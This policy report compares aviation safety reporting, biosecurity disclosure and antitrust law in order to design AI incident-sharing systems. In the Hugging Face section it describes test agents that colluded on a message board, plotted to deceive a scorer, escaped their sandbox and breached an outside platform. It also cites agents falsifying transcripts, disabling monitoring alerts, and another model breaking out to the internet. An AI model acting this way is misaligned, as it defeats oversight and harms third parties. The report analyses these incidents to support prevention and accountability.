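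In return, the FAA limits its penalties. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days of learning of it, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or incidents that reveal a lack of competence. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

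NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These numbers do not show how dangerous flying is, because a rise may only mean that more pilots are willing to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistics based on the reports.

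NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but after one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

### How airlines agree on fixes

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. GAO estimated that if the accident rate did not improve, growing traffic would bring up to nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate by 80% in ten years, and airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet it.

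In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described how it works. Industry and government each supply a co-chair, and every member sends an official senior enough to commit that member to action. Members speak in confidence, and CAST cannot share sensitive data without the owner's consent.

CAST began with accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. A team took ten well-documented cases, set out the events in each, identified what people had done wrong or failed to do, and proposed 106 possible remedies, which it scored for effectiveness. Another team then asked whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and practical, and whether airlines could adopt it without a long wait for new regulations. CAST turned the best into plans that specified who would do what, by when and at what cost. By October 2007 it had 65 such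 projects for all types of accident and had completed 40.

Joining CAST is voluntary. But according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identifies, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

CAST at first studied crashes, but as these became rarer it needed to find problems earlier. Around 2007 the FAA and the industry started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which pools airlines' flight data and safety reports. By 2018 its members included 46 scheduled airlines, and its data came from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

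One of its studies looked at the alarms that warn pilots of high ground. Pilots had reported that these sometimes went off when there was no danger, so crews learned to ignore them. Analysts used the pooled data to find what caused the false alarms, CAST agreed on two fixes, and reports of the problem fell. A single airline might have blamed the same alarms on its own pilots or routes.

### How much safer flying became

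Matthews reported that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. To get this figure, CAST's analysts scored each past accident for severity, estimated how far each safety project would have reduced the risk of that accident, and adjusted for how much of the project the industry had carried out. The 73% is therefore the share of the risk in accidents from 1987 to 2000 that the completed work should have removed.

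This figure is a model estimate that depends on the judgement of people inside the programme. If a fix worked less well than they expected, the true figure would be lower. A danger that had caused none of the earlier accidents would not affect the estimate.

Accident counts also show a large improvement. AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* cites a New York Times report that the accident rate fell by 65% in ten years. The FAA says that fatality risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, but it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. These figures use different measures and periods, and none isolates CAST's contribution, because almost the whole industry took part, as with INPO.

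Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single crash can change the trend. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over those 23 years, with a combined risk of 13.9 "full planeload equivalents", a measure in which an accident that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. The average is about 0.6 a year, so one crash without survivors exceeds the annual average.

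By CAST's own estimate, the safety projects cost $540 million over 13 years and saved more than $670 million a year through fewer accidents. AI developers have no comparable figures to show their investors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing withheld information about a serious problem from the FAA even though it was a member of CAST. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

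The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the agency's interests. In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

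Airline pilots could not warn NASA about the software before the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. After that crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. Neither crash appears in the US accident figures, because both airlines were foreign.

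Thomas's proposed safety officers would be in a similar position to Boeing's delegated employees, because a developer would pay them while an outside body relied on their signature. The Boeing case suggests that the officers should sometimes be required, not just allowed, to take concerns to that body's board, and that the board should automatically receive test results showing a serious danger.

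### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

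NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA did not analyse such data adequately or act in time. The FAA also did not act on recommendations from local controllers and other helicopter operators who had pointed out where conflicts were likely. The NTSB listed both failures in its finding of probable cause, along with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path.

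The Army had not monitored flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting, so it did not notice how often its crews flew above the permitted altitude. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists a lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues, and FedScoop quotes the board's finding that limited access to data on close approaches had made the danger harder to identify. Airlines covering 99% of commercial operations had joined the shared programme, but the helicopter in this collision belonged to the Army, which contributed very little.

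Many people had already filed reports, so more candour would not have been enough. A safety consortium would need to make a named person responsible for answering each serious warning by a deadline, and publish the number still unanswered. NASA's reporting system has no such power over the FAA.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure by an AI developer came to light because the victim noticed it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to what it believed was an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran as agents, so they could use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw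 and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service for installing software. On 8 July one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

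Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. One agent coordinated hundreds of others in looking for ways to deceive the scorer. On 11 July this led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to get into Hugging Face.

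The intruders reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected them, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July, without naming OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the intruders were its own agents. It says it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was long over and the FBI had been alerted.

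OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company over three visits and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI because there was too much to read. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers.

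METR also found that agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small. Any programme that pools AI transcripts as airlines pool flight data would need records that the agents cannot alter.

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not been asked to check OpenAI's account, its planned fixes, or an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It stood by those conclusions but acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators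 in future had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country.

### How an aviation-style system would have handled it

An equivalent of NASA's system would have been most useful before the attack. The attorney general alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Under such a system, an engineer who saw something like this could have reported it to a neutral body without first asking the company's lawyers. The body could then have warned all developers to check whether their agents could escape through the service that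 installs the agents' software.

A team like CAST's could have broken the July attack into steps and looked for a remedy for each. Developers could check that test tasks are possible, keep agents from writing to a shared service, and raise an alarm when agents that should be working alone start exchanging thousands of messages. With pooled data, analysts could run the same search for unauthorised communication on every developer's transcripts. Anthropic missed one of its four break-ins when it searched alone.

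The attack itself would not have qualified for protection. In aviation terms it was an accident, so independent investigators would have taken over and the regulator could still have imposed penalties.

Some of aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy. Many thousands of pilots could have sent in any given anonymous report, but there are only five or so frontier developers, so readers could easily guess which one a report came from. An engineer who reported a failure would need protection from their employer as well as from the government. Developers also cannot report failures they have not noticed, which was OpenAI's main problem in July.

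Developers may also fail to act on warnings. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system. It did so, then found its own way to the wider internet, which he had not asked it to do. Developers therefore knew, before OpenAI ran its own test, that a capable model might escape from a test environment.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange and other designs

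On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a week-old group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which introduced the draft, cites NASA's reporting system as a precedent.

Members would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) adds that the reports would include misbehaviour by agents. SAFE would notify the organisations affected, look for failures that recur across companies and recommend defences. These might include reusable tests and rules for detecting an attack.

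Cybersecurity Dive reports that a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to report an incident to SAFE. The member would then have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal, security and investigative constraints. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility, although its first statement might have counted as a preliminary report.

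The public report makes SAFE quite different from NASA's system. A pilot who reports a mistake can expect to remain anonymous, while a SAFE member would describe its failure publicly within a month. Public reporting improves accountability but gives companies a reason not to classify something as an incident. SAFE also cannot promise that a regulator will waive a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft.

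Researchers have proposed designs that could fill some of these gaps. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. They treat a system's main features as separate choices, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether it covers near misses, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. So a government could require reports of serious harm while a consortium collected near misses voluntarily and without names. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, focus on the evidence an investigator would need, such as logs of what an agent did and details of the tools it used. Developers would have to keep those records before they knew anything had gone wrong.

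METR wants independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In a more thorough inquiry, they might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Six days at a company would hardly be enough time for this work.

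### What California's lawsuit teaches company lawyers

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED explains that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents or not disclosed them.

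Disclosure soon brought legal trouble. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance.

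Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cited the company's October disclosure that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers would benefit from knowing both things, but a lawyer at one of those companies could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings helps a future plaintiff. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

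The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Bonta also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under court order, and either could cost far more.

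Companies also take a risk when they don't disclose failures. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of obstructing his inquiry by withholding details of the rest. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to answer subpoenas fully, volunteer little and stop making public promises about safety, since broken promises are part of the alleged deception. That would protect the company, but its competitors would have to discover the same failures for themselves.

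Aviation's rules suggest a compromise in which a developer that promptly reported an inadvertent escape that harmed nobody would avoid penalties for it, and the state could not use the report as evidence. Attacks on outsiders, deliberate violations and crimes would get no protection. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents might have qualified for protection, but the Hugging Face attack would not have. The state could still have sued over the attack, and other developers might have learned about the earlier escapes in time to check their own systems. A consortium could not grant this immunity by itself. A federal rule like the one for pilots would not have bound a state attorney general, because that rule restrains only the FAA.

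## What can be shared when a finding is itself dangerous? The record of biosecurity

When NASA warns pilots about a marking that is hard to see, nobody can use the warning to cause a crash. A report of a new way around an AI model's safeguards is riskier to circulate. The details that let other developers check their own models would also help an attacker, but without those details the developers may not know what to fix.

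Biologists have argued for more than two decades about how much of a dangerous finding to share. The companies that sell them DNA have had to find practical answers, because a few of the sequences they could make are dangerous.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that researchers send as text. In 2009, five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium so that they would all check orders in the same way.

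Two of the consortium's founders had earlier proposed a cheaper method in which software alone would decide. A rival trade association based in Germany was drafting a code that required human experts to look at suspicious matches. After critics attacked the cheaper method, the consortium required expert review too. Competition between industry bodies can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, although the US government was drafting its own guidance at the time, which probably helped.

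Under the consortium's protocol, a member compares each order with a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether it matters. The member also verifies the customer's identity, checks the name against lists of sanctioned people and organisations, and keeps records for years. If the member still has doubts, it can refuse the order and tell the authorities. This screening checks purchases without inspecting laboratories, so it avoids the difficulty that contributed to the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention's protocol.

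The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world market. It cannot fine them, and a supplier can stay in business without joining. Screening costs money, mainly because experts have to review false alarms, so a supplier that skips it can sell more cheaply and deliver sooner.

A large market share is also weak evidence that the members screen well. In a test made public in 2024, researchers led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. The disguises worked on 36 of the suppliers, which shipped the fragments. The sales were legal.

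A list of the suppliers that failed screening tests would help honest customers and regulators, but it would also help a terrorist. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio therefore make "strategic ambiguity" one of their goals for 2030. They want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. To measure that without helping a bad actor, a consortium or regulator would have to collect each supplier's results and publish only the total.

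Until recently the US government only recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Biden administration announced a screening condition for federally funded researchers in 2024, but the Trump administration ordered a rewrite in May 2025. The new version came out on 5 November 2026, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Researchers with federal money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers the government has approved. The suppliers must verify customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) or more. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

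Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 welcomed the change but pointed out large gaps. Esvelt noted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, though he hopes suppliers will extend the same checks to everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the policy does not cover. Drew Endy of Stanford said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to do a lot of work quickly without knowing whether it would get the money.

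According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, only Congress can close the main gap, and the legislative text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists companies' support for codified screening among the reasons the policy has gained political momentum. A supplier that already pays for screening has an interest in a law that makes its competitors pay too, as Thomas argued about AI safety testing.

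### The Wittmann study, from discovery to publication

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known dangers. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began testing whether AI protein-design tools could evade it by proposing altered versions of a dangerous protein that the software would not recognise but that might still work. An early trial suggested they could.

The researchers told the people who could fix the problem before they told the public, as computer security specialists do with a newly discovered software flaw. They confidentially alerted officials, DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz describe the work as a cross-sector effort. The team included employees of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two members of the gene synthesis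 consortium.

For the full test, the team used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems (heise, *Study*). Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the resulting paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Results differed widely among the four systems. The makers of three systems updated their software, and the team repeated the test.

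After the repair, the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. Suppliers still need to check who their customers are, because the systems missed the rest. The study took place entirely on computers, and nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked as real proteins. It also started from proteins already known to be harmful. One expert who commented through the Science Media Centre thought it would be much harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has yet made.

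*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, about two years after the first trial. According to Horvitz, quiet work on a fix took ten months of that time.

Several parties made decisions, and none had authority over the others. Microsoft's researchers chose whom to tell and how long to wait. Each software maker chose whether to change its product, and one did not. Each supplier chose whether to install the update. The editors of *Science* then agreed to publish a paper whose data and code most readers could not see. Journals usually refuse, because other scientists need the data and code to check the work.

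The sensitive material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS keeps it in tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the software that generated the variants. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access to the restricted tiers, and experts check each applicant's identity and intended use. Approved applicants sign an agreement covering use and secrecy. IBBIS can release material that no longer poses a risk, and the scheme provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

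This is a careful arrangement, but IBBIS, which runs it, is not entirely independent. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme, and Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the paper, worked there. In his description of the scheme, Horvitz does not mention an outside appeal for applicants whom IBBIS turns down.

The case was also easier than most because only a handful of companies made the software, they could repair it without rebuilding anything, and none of them lost customers by keeping quiet for a few months. AI developers are in a similar position with many of the jailbreaks they already share through the Frontier Model Forum, since each developer can train its model to resist a jailbreak before the details become public.

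### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In 2011, fourteen years before the Wittmann paper, two teams of virologists had dangerous results and no suitable way to share them. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier's team submitted a paper to *Science* that year, and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*.

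The US National Institutes of Health had paid for the research. In December 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. But health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating had good reason to want those details, which would let them look for the same mutations in wild birds and poultry. The government said it would find a way to give the full papers to people who needed them, and the journals waited for its proposal.

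No workable scheme for restricted sharing appeared. In February 2012 a group of experts, most of them flu researchers, met at the World Health Organization and concluded that nobody could quickly set up a body to hold the details and decide who should see them. They recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. US export controls were also an obstacle. They exempt research that scientists publish openly, but a paper with restricted readers might have needed licences before it could go abroad.

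The advisory board reconsidered in March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*, and he challenged that requirement in court. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year.

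Through IBBIS or a similar body, health officials could have applied for the list of mutations while the public read a summary. That would not have settled when to release the full list. Wittmann's team could wait for a software update, but the flu virus had no comparable fix, so there was no clear point at which to stop withholding the details.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

By late 2026, AI developers had their own dangerous finding, which concerned cryptography. This is the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and software updates. A weakness in a common method could expose all of them, and replacing the method can take years.

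Anthropic simply published results that threatened no cryptography in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher, and reported that neither affected any production system. The company was slightly more cautious on 30 November with its research on lattices, the mathematics behind many methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (2026), it first showed the results to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group judged that the results did not threaten cryptography in use.

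The companies kept other findings secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had been going on since the summer.

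On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the methods affected. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption at once. It also listed several methods for them to find and remove, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

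The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Accounts of what happened next conflict. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work, and that the NSA might require security clearances and a first look at new findings. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) then reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the reports of a request.

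In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The statement, which does not mention a pause, says that the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both planned to move their systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

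The secrecy had drawbacks. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts tried to work out the secret from fragments. One looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the companies might have found an attack on a family of codes that many websites use. If he was right, foreign intelligence services could have drawn the same conclusion, while ordinary companies still did not know how worried to be. Soghoian fears that panic will push them into rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down. Other specialists told businesses to stay calm but adopt the new methods quickly (Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

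### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

The reported pause conflated limiting disclosure with slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but opposes slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). People trust cryptographic methods because experts have spent decades attacking them in the open. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a domestic pause would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery.

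The companies quoted Goldwasser in their statement, and their own experience supports her argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other, a third laboratory may well do so too. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a commercial interest that Fortune disclosed alongside her article. The developers also have a commercial interest, because they want to continue their work.

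Her argument is weaker against the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own. An attacker cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed, so a pause of several months could matter if the most important systems changed their encryption in that time. The case for a pause depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how soon the defenders can finish. A pause that lasted until everyone had changed would be much harder to justify, since Trump's order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to do so.

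### Who holds the secret, and who can object

The three cases came out differently largely because of who controlled the details.

| | H5N1 papers | Wittmann study | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the details | The two teams, the journals and US officials | The researchers, then IBBIS | The companies and the US government |
| Who could see them | Reviewers and official advisers | People who could repair the software, then approved applicants | People sworn to secrecy |
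| When the public learned | In full, some months after submission | After the repair, with sensitive parts withheld | A vague warning in December 2026, with no date for more |
| Who could object | Advisers who voted, outside experts and a court | The journal's editors and reviewers | Nobody outside the companies and the government |

Whoever holds a dangerous finding should not benefit from leaving the flaw unrepaired. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it protects American codes and also breaks foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants NIST to speak for the government instead. A body run by AI developers would have a different conflict of interest, because its members compete with one another. An AI consortium would do better to give its most sensitive findings to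 a custodian that neither sells models nor breaks codes, and to fund that custodian through an endowment that no single member could withdraw.

Access should go first to the people who can fix the problem. For a jailbreak, that means the safety staff of a few developers, who could receive it under an agreement not to pass it to colleagues who build products. For a flaw in common encryption, it would mean almost everyone who runs a server, and nobody can brief that many people in secret. It is then more practical to tell them what to do without telling them why, as the NSA did. The people writing such instructions should assume that experts will read them for clues. They could ask operators to replace a broad range of encryption methods at once, so that the list does not reveal which one is flawed, although that makes the work more expensive.

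A decision to keep a finding secret also needs a review date. Researchers who find software flaws often give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. A fixed 90-day limit would be reckless for flaws in encryption, but the custodian could review each secret finding every 90 days and release it unless someone showed that a repair was still under way. Without a review date, an embarrassed company or an intelligence agency could keep a finding secret long after the danger had passed.

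The cryptography case is weakest on the right to object. Soghoian recognizes that outsiders who know the details risk losing access to further information if they speak, and he wants cryptographers briefed and allowed to talk. A workable version would be a small standing panel, cleared to read everything, that could publish its conclusion and its vote without the technical reasons. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did something similar within days for the lattice research, which it could discuss freely. The public could learn something from the 12 to 6 vote in 2012 without understanding the ferret experiments.

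## Whether competition law and liability allow rivals to cooperate

If a custodian is ready to pass a jailbreak to the safety staff of several developers, the developers' lawyers will ask whether the exchange is legal, because the companies compete for the same customers. US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal even when they mean well. The lawyers will also worry that someone who sues a developer may be able to read the report.

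### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering why the companies made them.

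The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both enforce the Act. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins receives three times the damages. For example, if ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their losses would total $240 million and the award would be $720 million.

A violation requires an agreement. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that if a developer decides on its own to stop work on a model, it has not agreed to anything, so it runs little antitrust risk even if its rivals then do the same.

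### Threat reports, joint tests and release standards

Sharing a threat report carries the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI tells Google about a prompt that defeats its safeguards, the warning doesn't limit what either company sells, and a court would probably uphold the exchange under the rule of reason. The risk grows if the report also mentions a release date or a planned price, because competitors can use such information to collude.

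Joint testing is similar if the models are already on sale, but testers of an unreleased model learn what a competitor is about to launch. OpenAI and Anthropic included only released models in their 2025 joint tests, and Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have been a reason. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by running the tests and telling the other developers only about dangers they need to check for.

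A common release standard is riskier because it affects which products reach the market. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, but the companies that write a standard may use it to keep out a competitor. The Supreme Court decided in *Hydrolevel* (1982) that a standards body can be liable for this even if its leaders knew nothing about it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a safety code for boilers, which many states and cities had written into law. A small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, but only after a short delay. An executive of Hydrolevel's main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about such delays. The chairman wrote the society's answer, which suggested that the devices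 were unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing from this, because the men had appeared to act with its authority. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could face the same kind of claim if an engineer from one of its founders interpreted a benchmark in a way that kept a smaller developer's model off the market. SAFA would be safer if permanent staff interpreted benchmarks and companies outside SAFA could appeal.

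### Agreeing to pause

The highest risk comes from an agreement to stop developing or releasing models. The most detailed plan for one is the scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
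3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer and any outside auditors investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. The scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. Both decisions could cost a company billions of dollars.

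Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead's 2025 paper assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, although they face public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To pause under a contract with one another | High, because a court may treat it as illegal *per se* |
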